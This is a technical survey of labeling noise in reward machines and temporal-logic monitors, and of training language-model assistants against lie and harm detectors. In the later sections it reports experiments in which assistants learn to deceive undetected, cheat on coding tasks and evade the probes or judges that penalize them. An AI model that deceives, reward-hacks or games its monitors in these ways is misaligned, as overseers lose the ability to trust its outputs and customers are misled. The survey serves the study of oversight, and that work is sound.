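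Averaged over eight training runs, TDM performed about as well in all four environments as an agent with access to the true labels. An agent that used only memory, not the reward machine, made little progress in any environment. TDM also gave the most accurate beliefs on test runs generated by a random policy.

The method needs more information than the other two. In the three larger environments, Li and colleagues trained its model on 2,000 episodes labeled with the true state of the reward machine, and a new reward machine would require a new model. They warn that there may be too little data on rare transitions. Their Traffic Light data cover about 103,000 steps, which would include about ten examples of harm at the insurer's rate of 1 in 10,000 steps.

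Naive and IBU can use a general-purpose model instead of one trained on labeled data. In Traffic Light, GPT-4o evaluated the propositions from images without special training and was nearly as effective as a trained model.

All these agents also received true rewards during training. Errors in the labels limited what an agent knew but never changed its rewards, so the choice of model doesn't affect which policy is optimal, as Li and colleagues prove. An insurer that could compute true rewards for honesty during training would already have solved much of its problem.

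### Learning a reward machine from noisy labels

So far the engineer has written the reward machine and only the labels are uncertain. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced Prob-IRM, a method that learns the machine as well. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends it to continuous environments and tests it more thoroughly. The newer version works as follows:

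1. Bayes' rule converts each sensor reading into a probability that the proposition is true.
2. For each run, the method draws ten possible label traces from these probabilities.
3. A logic-programming system called ILASP looks for a simple reward machine that classifies the traces correctly. It may ignore some of them at a penalty, which is higher for traces that came up often.
4. The agent trains with this machine and an IBU-style belief about its state. If the belief too often disagrees with how episodes actually end, ILASP learns a new machine.

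In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required propositions were noisy. On the grid, Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee, with or without mail, about as reliably as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, although it took longer. It also learned to visit four locations in order, but it did worse at the highest noise level because of one difficult set of maps. In a continuous environment with moving balls, it solved all three tasks at every noise level. An older method that assumes perfect labels did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with noise.

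The paper gives the noise levels as "sensor confidence" of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that a detection is correct. Because the locations are rare, even 0.8 requires a very good sensor. With two coffee machines on 108 cells, Bayes' rule gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% at a confidence of 0.8. If the experiments used similar priors, the noisiest coffee sensor was wrong in only about one step in 200, although the paper describes its confidence level as a 20% error rate.

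Even so, agents struggled with longer tasks. At a confidence of 0.8, they did well when they had to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to decline at four and dropped sharply at five. According to the paper, this happens because the chance of observing a successful run without labeling errors falls exponentially with task length, which leaves too few such runs to learn from.

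With noise on all three sensors in the coffee task, the learned machine outperformed the correct one. At every step, the correct machine shifts a little belief toward "task complete", because both sensors might have missed something or reported something false. These shifts can add up over a long episode and end the run early. The learned machine accumulates this belief more slowly. A formula that states the requirement exactly may therefore not be the best one to use with noisy labels.

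Prob-IRM relies on three assumptions:

- Given its own sensor's reading, a proposition's probability doesn't depend on the other sensors.
- The agent learns with certainty whether an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal.
- The reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise.

The second assumption is reasonable for coffee deliveries, where a supervisor can see the result, but much less plausible for deception, since a deceived customer may leave satisfied. The belief update also shares IBU's weakness of counting repeated readings as new evidence. When the robot stays at the same coffee machine for two more steps with the same reading, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 96%. The paper acknowledges this and reports that it had little effect in its experiments.

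### From a confusion matrix to a probability

The union bound doesn't account for how the system uses its labels. An engineer who has a model of the system can calculate the effect of the errors exactly. Badithela and colleagues start from a confusion matrix C, where C(y, x) is the probability that a classifier outputs y when the true class is x. For two classes, the matrix contains the true and false positive rates and their complements.

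Their algorithm builds a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. For a fixed true environment x, the probability of moving from system state s to s′ is

Pr(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x),

where the sum runs over all reports y that would make the controller move from s to s′. A standard model checker then calculates the probability that the chain satisfies an LTL formula.

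In their example, a car must stop just before a crossing if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, and must not stop there otherwise. The classifier recognizes a pedestrian with probability 10/15, reports some other object with probability 2/15 and reports an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down in nearly every step to stop in time. For nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, since both make the car slow down, and in the last step only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping is therefore

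(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

(The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

At low speed, most labels don't matter. Suppose there is an object on the sidewalk, the classifier mislabels it in 4 steps out of 15, and the car's top speed is 1. The union bound on the probability of a labeling error over the 50 or so steps to the crossing is far above 1. But the car can stop within one step, so only the label just before the crossing matters, and the car correctly keeps going with probability 13/15.

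The results also show why no single accuracy measure is enough. Tuning the classifier for a higher true positive rate makes the car stop more reliably for pedestrians, but also more often when nobody is there.

The calculation assumes that the environment doesn't change during the run, that the system has finitely many states, that the controller treats each report as true, and that the error rates from the test data still apply. It also assumes that errors are independent, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps.

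That last assumption, that errors are independent across steps, can make the result too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the classifier gave the same report for a particular pedestrian in every step, the fast car would stop with probability 0.67 instead of 0.089. But a system that needs only one correct report in ten steps would fail about once in 59,000 runs with independent errors, and in a third of runs with identical reports.

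*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the single matrix with a separate function α_e for each environment condition e. This function, estimated from recorded sensor data, maps each true state to a probability distribution over perceived states. Combining α_e with finite models of the controller and the vehicle gives a Markov chain with a distinguished error state.

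Separate conditions can capture some linked errors. Suppose the insurer's detector misses every deception about one old policy, which accounts for 1% of cases, and catches all others, so its average miss rate is 1%. Under a model with independent errors, the chance of missing all ten deceptions in a case would be 1 in 10²⁰, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Treating the old policy as a separate condition corrects this, but only if the engineer knows that the policy matters. Within each condition, the chain still draws errors independently at each step.

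### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that avoids adding up errors over steps. It treats each run as a single data point, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way.

Suppose the detector gives every step a score for harm, and auditors have marked the harmful steps in n past runs that contained harm. For each run, they note the lowest score that the detector gave to any harmful step. They then set the alarm threshold at the k-th smallest of these n numbers. The detector misses a harmful step in a new run only if the run's own lowest score is below the threshold, which would place it among the k lowest of all n + 1 runs. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this gives

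P(a new run with harm contains a missed harmful step) ≤ k/(n + 1).

With 199 runs and k = 2, the bound is 1%. A bound that low requires at least 99 runs. If harm occurs independently in 1 step in 10,000, only about a tenth of 1,000-step runs contain any, so finding 99 that do means reviewing roughly a million steps. The auditors can't use the detector itself to find these runs, because they would overlook the cases it tends to miss. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, and a threshold low enough to catch nearly all harm may flag most harmless steps too.

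The same idea works for any temporal formula with a numerical margin that is positive when the formula holds, like the scores in HypRL. For each of n runs, the auditors calculate the margin from the detector's labels and from the true labels, and record how much the detector overestimates it. Let q be the k-th largest overestimate. In a new run, the overestimate exceeds q with probability at most k/(n + 1). The insurer can accept every run whose estimated margin is greater than q.

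The guarantee is also less useful when acceptance is rare, because it limits the share of all runs that the insurer wrongly accepts, not the share of accepted runs that are violations. If the limit is 1% and the insurer accepts only 2% of runs, up to half of the accepted runs could be violations.

The main assumption, exchangeability, is a strong one. New products or different customers can violate it. Retraining the assistant can also violate it, because the detector's error rates may change with the policy.

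## Learned detectors when the agent is trained against them

A threshold that auditors calibrate on past runs is reliable only while new runs resemble the old ones, and training is meant to change the runs. Suppose the insurer penalizes its assistant whenever a detector outputs "deceived". Penalties become rarer if the assistant becomes more honest or if the detector misses more deceptions, and the reward alone doesn't show which has happened.

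### Building a detector

To build a detector for harm or deception, an engineer collects labeled examples, trains a classifier on them and chooses a threshold. Cundy and Gleave (2025) did this for lies in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

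Their classifier is a linear probe, which uses logistic regression to turn the language model's activations into a score between 0 and 1. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while processing text, and the probe takes them from the middle layer at the end of the answer. Other detectors use only the text, such as a safety judge, which is a model that gives the probability that a response helps someone cause harm.

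Cundy and Gleave's probe caught about 35% of lies at a threshold that produced almost no false alarms. Catching more than 99% required flagging over 10% of truthful answers. The probe's AUC, a common summary of performance across all thresholds, was 0.993. This means a random lie had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random truthful answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels limit what a detector can learn. In DolusChat, an answer is deceptive if it contradicts the background information. Unlike the formal definitions of deception, this criterion ignores intention, so an honest misreading would count as a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related ambiguity. If a model gives the true answer in every training example because its instructions require it, "true" and "as instructed" have identical labels, and a probe may have learned either. The labels differ only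 when the instructions require a lie.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Suppose that 10% of the assistant's candidate answers are deceptive, that the detector passes 1% of those, and that deceptive answers score higher than honest ones because they save the insurer money. The system generates n independent candidates, discards those the detector flags and sends the one with the highest score. One candidate in 1,000 is an undetected deception, so the probability of sending one is 1 − 0.999^n:

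| Candidates | Probability of sending an undetected deception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The detector is the same in every row. It flags 99% of deceptive candidates but none of the deceptive answers customers receive, because the system sends only answers the detector did not flag.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent. If the detector instead misses every deceptive answer to 1% of questions, and none to the others, the overall probability can't exceed 1% however large n is. But customers who ask one of those questions will almost certainly receive a deceptive answer when n is 100.

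Reinforcement learning also selects for high rewards, by making the responses that earn them more likely. Unlike in best-of-n selection, what the model learns on one question can affect its responses to others. A detector's systematic errors therefore matter more than its random ones, which have no pattern for the model to learn. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with a small language model that could cheat on coding tasks. They compared real detectors with simulated ones that used the true labels with a random share flipped. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

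A detector can lose accuracy even if training never uses it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues, who tested deception probes outside the domain they were trained on. After reinforcement learning that did not use the probes in its reward, the mean AUC over four models was 0.376, worse than guessing, although it varied widely between models. The error bounds for a temporal monitor therefore need detector error rates measured on the finished assistant.

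### Labeling preferences with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave studied a more indirect way to use a detector, which they call SOLiD. It assumes that expert labelers are expensive and that cheap labelers prefer lies they don't notice. The protocol has four steps:

1. Experts label a small share of the examples, 5% in the main experiments, and the engineer trains the detector on them.
2. The detector scores both answers in every remaining pair. Experts judge the answers it flags, and cheap labelers judge the rest.
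3. An undetected lie receives a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.
4. These rewards determine how often the labelers prefer each answer, and the assistant trains on the preferences.

The experiments simulated the labelers with a formula. If R_t and R_d are the rewards of the truthful and the deceptive answer, the truthful one wins with probability

e^(R_t) / (e^(R_t) + e^(R_d)).

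An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, which doesn't fit their formula.)

They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, using two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the preferences. The assistant then generates several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highest. Three of the trained assistants produced these results on 100 test questions:

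| Method | True positive rate of the detector | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO generally led to deception in over 85% of answers when the detector's true positive rate was below roughly 70 to 75%, while deception under DPO stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

With a true positive rate of t, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third. At 57%, a lie earns only 0.29 points on average, so the assistant would earn more by telling the truth if the detector caught its lies at that rate. The average reward therefore can't explain the 93%. But GRPO gave the assistant feedback on its own answers, so it could favor the lies that scored well. When the reward model was more accurate, the detector needed a higher true positive rate before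 training produced an honest assistant.

### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Larger models might be better at learning a detector's weaknesses, but their activations might also reveal lies more clearly. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same rewards on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and kept all models about equally close to their starting points.

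At a true positive rate of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. For true positive rates of at least 80%, the downward trend held even without the largest model, which could be trained only once per setting. The trend for Qwen was similar at high true positive rates but noisier.

The 14% is a share of all answers, not of lies, so it doesn't show that the detector's miss rate rose from 1% to 14%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also counted a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used for labeling. In the earlier study, the 0.999 threshold caught only about 80% of lies, so the labeling detector might have caught some of the lies in the 14%.

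Larger models also did better partly because they started out more honest. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they invented facts, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. A regression suggests that a model's honesty at the start of reinforcement learning and the reward model's preference for undetected lies have effects of similar size. With weaker detectors, that preference was stronger in larger models.

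Nearly all the lies in these experiments were ones a model had been asked to write. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had models generate their own answers, some were deceptive without instruction. The detector flagged only 9% of these in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in the 70-billion-parameter model, although it separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that the missed lies are subtle, and that some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. That makes the result less alarming, but the 99% figure doesn't apply to uninstructed deception, which an insurer would care about most.

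### Detectors trained on different data

An insurer may have no labeled lies about insurance and have to train its detector on something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three kinds of mismatch:

| Training data for the detector | Application | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| answers by other models | the 8-billion Llama model's own answers | more than half of truthful answers at high true positive rates |
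| MASK, 1,000 examples with pressure to lie | DolusChat | over 30% for Qwen at a true positive rate of 90%, about 50% for the 8-billion Llama model at 99% |
| 612 simple true or false statements | DolusChat | higher than with a DolusChat detector |

With the last two detectors, undetected deception stayed close to the level for a detector trained on DolusChat, particularly in larger models. The mismatch mainly increased false alarms, each of which goes to an expert.

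A variant of the protocol, SOLiD-Defer, avoids expert review of flagged answers by giving each one a reward of −1, even if it is truthful. With 60,000 pairs, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this avoids 48,600 reviews. Cundy and Gleave found signs that deception increased again when the true positive rate exceeded 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not reproduce this, even with a false positive rate of about 50%. In their main experiments, both versions of the protocol led to undetected deception in about 10 to 20% of answers at true positive rates of 90% or more.

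### Labeling data or penalizing the output

In SOLiD, the detector scores a fixed set of answers once, before the assistant trains. The alternative is to score every answer the assistant generates during training and subtract a penalty from the reward if the detector flags it. A reward machine that applies a penalty for the label "deceived" works this way. Training a model directly against a detector can teach the model to evade it.

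Under SOLiD, the assistant still gets the highest reward for undetected lies, but it gets less information about which lies those are, because it can learn about the detector only through noisy preferences and a reward model that imitates them. A higher true positive rate makes the detector's remaining errors harder to learn, since the reward model sees fewer of them. With about 55,000 pairs, the reward model trains on about 16,500 undetected lies at a true positive rate of 70%, but only about 550 at 99%. In Cundy and Gleave's tests, a reward model recognized about 70% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 60%, about 35% when it was 88%, and almost none near 100%.

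Wong and colleagues used direct penalties in a coding task, and most runs still ended in cheating, whether the penalty came from a probe or a language model judge. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but raised the risk that the agent would learn to evade the detector. These experiments used a different task and model from the SOLiD studies, so they don't show how much of the difference in results is due to SOLiD's indirect use of the detector.

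### Harm classifiers as rewards

Several recent projects use detectors directly as rewards. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses activation probes to find made-up names and other made-up entities in a model's answers, and rewards corrections according to the probes' grades. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a separate monitor that intervenes in conversations. The monitor's reward depends on a classifier's harm score for the whole conversation, and a penalty keeps the monitor close to its starting version.

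*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how a learned detector's errors change when an assistant is trained against it. The detector, Jev, is a commercial safety judge that returns the probability p that a response is harmful, and the assistant's reward on harmful requests was 1 − p. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labeled harmful (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

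During training, Lee and colleagues used a second judge, which had no influence on the reward, to track two quantities. The first was the share of all responses to harmful requests that were harmful and that Jev confidently passed. The second was Jev's miss rate, the share of harmful responses that it confidently passed. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose an assistant initially gives 100 harmful responses in 1,000 and Jev misses 10 of them, a miss rate of 10%. If training reduces this to 20 harmful responses in 1,000 and Jev misses 6, the miss rate triples to 30%, but customers receive fewer undetected harmful responses.

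With the probability reward, the number of undetected harmful responses fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, while the miss rate usually rose. When Lee and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the number of undetected harmful responses rose significantly in both runs. One likely reason is that a response with p = 0.49 gets the same reward as one with p = 0.01, so the reward does not push the assistant further away from harm.

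Combined with a reward for helpfulness, the probability reward cut the success rate of harmful requests on the standard HarmBench test from 28.7% to at most 3.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But Jev's miss rate rose, so an insurer that kept using the original 11.2% would misestimate how much harm remained.

### Limiting how far the assistant can move

Regularization penalizes the assistant for departing from a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the assistant's responses y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the assistant and the reference model assign to y. Training maximizes the reward minus a coefficient β times the divergence.

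Cundy and Gleave varied β with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. As β increased, deception fell towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

The reason regularization works also shows its limit. If a type of response has probability p under the reference model and q after training, the divergence is at least

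q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the divergence for whole responses must not exceed 0.15, the target that Hollinsworth and colleagues used. If 0.1% of the reference model's answers are undetected lies, training can raise that share to about 5% at most. But if 47% of its answers are deceptive, the limit allows about 74%. One of their runs, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70% detector, had these same shares of 47% and 74%. The close match may be partly luck, since each figure comes from 200 answers. Still, it illustrates that staying close to a reference model helps only if that model is honest.

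Regularization also restricts useful learning. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong regularization is practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β. Regularization also isn't always enough to prevent cheating. Wong and colleagues included a KL penalty in their runs, and most runs still ended in cheating.

### Retraining the detector

An engineer can retrain the detector on the assistant's latest behavior, but the benefit seems to depend on how training used the detector. In the SOLiD experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of the finished 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The measured rate of undetected deception didn't change, so the old probe had not become outdated.

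Wong and colleagues, who used direct penalties, trained a new probe on cheating from three earlier runs that had no detector. The new probe suppressed cheating when they repeated those three runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, it became less reliable during training, and its scores drifted about as much as those of the original probe, which they had trained on other tasks.

Retraining also requires examples of what the old detector missed, so the insurer needs people to review a random sample of unflagged replies. Any further training of the agent makes the sample out of date.

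### Keeping a detector out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend a second, held-out detector to check whether the assistant has adapted to the first. This works best if the two detectors make different mistakes, but Lee and colleagues found a large overlap in the errors of existing classifiers. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, confidently missed 12.4% of harmful responses overall, but it missed 16 of the 30 that Jev had missed. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about four of those 30. Larger judges were no better on the hardest cases. Of ten responses that Jev had confidently passed and human reviewers labeled harmful, no language-model judge caught more than one.

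A held-out detector can also become less accurate as the assistant changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two prompts for GPT-4o, which judged their assistants' answers but played no part in the rewards. On 200 answers from a trained assistant, GPT-4o classified 57.5% as deceptive with the older prompt and 74% with the newer one. A human reviewer who didn't know either verdict sided with the newer prompt on 28 of the 33 answers where the two disagreed. On answers from the original model, the reviewer had sided with the newer prompt in 15 of 27 disagreements and with the older one in 10. The older prompt therefore underestimated deception most for the assistant that had trained under pressure to deceive.

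The insurer must also not use the held-out detector to choose between assistants. If it trains 20 versions and deploys the one that the held-out detector flags least often, it may be deploying the version whose deceptions that detector is most likely to miss.

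## Separate learned predicates or one learned reward model

The insurer could also train a single model to score whole conversations, rather than separate detectors for deception and harm, and use the score as the assistant's reward. Such reward models are a standard part of chatbot training and are usually trained to predict how people rank alternative responses.

### Two designs for the claims assistant

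Requirement (a) says that the assistant must answer every complaint before the case closes. With separate predicates, three detectors recognize complaints, answers and closures, and a monitor applies

G(complaint → (¬closed U answered)).

A monolithic reward model reads the whole conversation and returns one number. For a conversation of 50 messages, the designs compare as follows:

| | Separate predicates and a formula | Monolithic reward model |
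|---|---|---|
| What it must learn | whether each message is a complaint, an answer or a closure | which conversations people prefer |
| Training data | 150 yes-or-no labels | one rating or ranking |
| Sources of error | wrong labels, a wrong formula, a missing proposition | any part of the score, with no label to inspect |
| What the insurer can change without retraining the model | the formula, the thresholds, any one detector | little, unless the model is a prompted language model with editable instructions |

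Suppose the insurer decides that no complaint may wait longer than three messages. With separate predicates, an engineer rewrites the formula and keeps the detectors. A single reward model needs new rankings and must learn the deadline from them. Either way, the assistant needs further training because its reward has changed. The advantage of separate predicates is limited to requirements about propositions the detectors already cover, so a rule against rudeness would need a new detector.

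Separate predicates are more fragile in one respect, because one incorrect "closed" label can reverse the verdict, whereas a single reward model that misreads one message may still score the conversation correctly.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

Alamdari and colleagues built their monitor on LTL progression. This technique rewrites the formula after every step, so that it states what the rest of the run must satisfy. Let prg(φ, σ) be what remains of φ after a step with label set σ. The main rules are:

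- prg(p, σ) is "true" if p is in σ, and "false" otherwise;
- prg(X φ, σ) = φ;
- prg(F φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∨ F φ;
- prg(G φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∧ G φ;
- prg(φ U ψ, σ) = prg(ψ, σ) ∨ (prg(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites each part separately. If C stands for the whole formula for requirement (a), a case might develop like this:

| Labels | Formula that remains | Verdict |
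|---|---|---|
| {complaint} | (¬closed U answered) ∧ C | undecided |
| {} | (¬closed U answered) ∧ C | undecided |
| {closed} | false | violated |

If the third label set were {answered}, only C would remain. The three possible remainders correspond to the states of the reward machine for the same requirement. C corresponds to "nothing outstanding", the longer formula to "complaint open", and "false" to "failed".

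An automaton could do the same job, but progression lets the insurer add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. The monitor also stores every step that changed the formula, so an auditor can find the complaint and the closure behind a verdict. In a variant called TRAC_R, the monitor restarts with the original formula after each violation, so it can find several violations in one log.

Progression sometimes fails to reach a verdict that is already certain. For example, no run can satisfy GF harm ∧ FG ¬harm, which requires harm to recur forever and also to stop for good, but progression never reduces this formula to "false". Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such formulas are rare in practice.

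### Auditing delivery, cooking and science logs

Alamdari and colleagues had several language-model agents produce logs in three simulated environments. They told the agents which rules to follow, but the agents sometimes broke them.

| Environment | Task | Rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | cook a meal | 4 | examine an item in the step after taking it |
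| ScienceWorld | measure a temperature | 5 | measure substance B before boxing it |

They then compared four ways of finding the violations:

- a language model reads the log and the rules in plain English;
- the model also receives examples of compliance and violation for each rule;
- the model receives those examples and the correct propositions for every step;
- a language model only labels the steps, and TRAC_R applies the rules.

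The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) and recall (the share of actual findings that the auditor reports). The monitor with language-model labels had the highest average F1 over 40 runs. Even with a small labeler, it scored higher than judges as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The third method is the most informative because it separates recognizing events from reasoning about their order. The judge received the propositions with instructions to treat them as true, so it no longer had to work out what had happened at each step. Its F1 score still did not reliably improve, so the judges' main weakness was in applying the rules over time. The task was demanding, though; in IPC-Trucks, a judge had to check every action against 27 rules in a single response.

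The labelers labeled 98 to 99% of propositions correctly in ScienceWorld and 87 to 99% in TextWorld. In IPC-Trucks, all six models scored between 77 and 79%, whatever their size. This suggests that the errors came from the labeling prompt or unclear propositions, and a larger model would not have fixed them. Even at 98% accuracy, 50 labels with independent errors are all correct only 36% of the time.

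The choice of ground truth favors the monitor. Alamdari and colleagues determined the correct verdicts by running TRAC_R with perfect labels, so their method could lose points only through labeling errors. A judge could also lose points by interpreting a rule differently. In TextWorld, for example, an agent may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps, and a violation counts at the fourth step. A judge that reported the violation when the agent took the knife would be wrong, although the prompt explained this convention.

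All the requirements were also already in LTL or easy to translate into it, and none depended on a proposition as hard to label as "deceived".

### Longer gaps, more rules and more propositions

To find out when the judges fail, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs in which every entry names an animal, a shape, a color and a number. The labels are obvious, and a model can't guess what comes next because the entries are random. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A occurs and B occurs at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible sequences of events. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

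| What increased | Smaller models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | declined from a gap of about 10, then fell close to guessing | stayed accurate on the simple rule, declined on the complex one |
| number of rules, from 1 to 20 | declined even on simple rules | declined on complex rules |
| number of propositions per step | declined even on the simple rule | stayed accurate on the simple rule, declined on the complex one |

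In the first test, the logs grew longer as the distance between events grew, so the test can't separate the effect of distance from that of length. In the test with several complex rules, the distance was about 23 steps for one rule, 117 for five, 91 for ten and 40 for twenty, so some of the decline between one and five rules may be due to distance.

Rewording the rules did not reliably help, even when the prompt included the LTL formula. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no external tools. Newer models may handle longer logs, or write a small program that does what the monitor does.

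The formula that remains after progression can also guide an agent. In one experiment, a monitor sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within three steps. When the risk was high, it chose the best of five new outputs, inserted the remaining requirement into the prompt, or switched to a version of the model that had only been told to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance, but an insurer would still have to find out which one works for its assistant.

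### Two reward models from the same data

The insurer's records may contain no case that closed with an unanswered complaint. A single reward model would then have no example of the violation. The detectors need only examples of complaints, answers and closures, which are common, and the formula specifies the forbidden combination.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, tested this advantage in a grid world and in a simulation of a robot with drawers and boxes. They recorded runs and labeled each step with propositions such as "at a red object". From these data they trained a labeler that feeds a reward machine, and also a single model that predicts the rewards for all the test tasks directly. Each then supplied the rewards for new agents. The table gives the agents' average scores under the true labels:

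| Task | Labeler and reward machine | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 0 |
| repeat this sequence as often as possible | 5.36 | 0 |
| visit red, blue and green objects in order, but avoid triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| hold up the red box as long as possible | 1,538 | 0 |
| find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 |

In the grid world, the single model predicted almost no reward for most runs, probably because successful runs were rare in its data. With the robot, agents earned high rewards from the single model but almost none under the true labels. Another task was to pick up three boxes in turn. No recorded run involved more than one box, so the single model had no successful runs to learn from. The reward machine could still combine the labels for the individual boxes.

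This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two designs, and the result is clear. But the tasks were reward machines over the labeled propositions, so the labels contained everything needed to determine the reward. A program also labeled the training data, and an insurer has no such program for deception. The agents with separate labels depended on extra rewards for progress, computed from the same data, and scored 0 on every robot task without them. The single model supplied such rewards too, so a lack of them doesn't explain its failure.

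### Temporal formulas as a reward for a language model

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model on temporal rules about how it uses tools. Every rule has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. This score made up half of the reward, correct answers a quarter, and similarity to a reference run the remaining quarter.

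On two task patterns absent from the training data, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and the share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Because the reward had three parts, we can't attribute the whole gain to the temporal rules. The propositions came from exact records of tool calls, so the experiment involved no labeling errors. It also didn't include a comparison with a single reward model.

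### Rule-based rewards for refusals

Other projects split a reward into predicates but have no use for temporal logic, because they score one response at a time. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI to teach a chatbot how to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Their reward works as follows:

1. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability of each proposition, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user".
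2. Rules combine the propositions into classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable". The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the classes sum to 1.
3. A linear model, with weights fitted to artificial rankings, turns these probabilities into a score.
4. Training adds this score to the output of a reward model that measures only helpfulness.

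For a prompt p and a response c, the total is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c),

where R_rm is the helpfulness score, the φᵢ are the probabilities and the wᵢ are their weights.

Grading was split into narrow questions because language models seemed to answer these more accurately than they graded a response against a long policy. Tuning the grader's prompts took only 518 hand-labeled responses, but accuracy depended heavily on the grader's size, rising from an average of 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

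Training with the rule-based reward scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness. Training on human safety rankings scored 91.7, partly because it made the chatbot refuse too many safe requests. But a chatbot trained only for helpfulness already scored 95.8, so the predicates added little by this measure. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of using separate predicates instead of a single model, because the two safety methods used different data and the rule-based reward still contained a monolithic model for helpfulness.

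### Rubrics and how assistants exploit them

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, often written for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on problems with known answers as a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, "matches the correct answer". Rubrics also work for problems that have no single correct answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they can improve training on mathematics too, because they penalize faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

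A weighted sum and a temporal formula treat violations differently. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and one is "does not deceive the customer", a deceptive reply can still score 0.9. Under G ¬deceived, the same reply fails. But one grading error changes the rubric score by only 0.1, while it reverses the formula's verdict.

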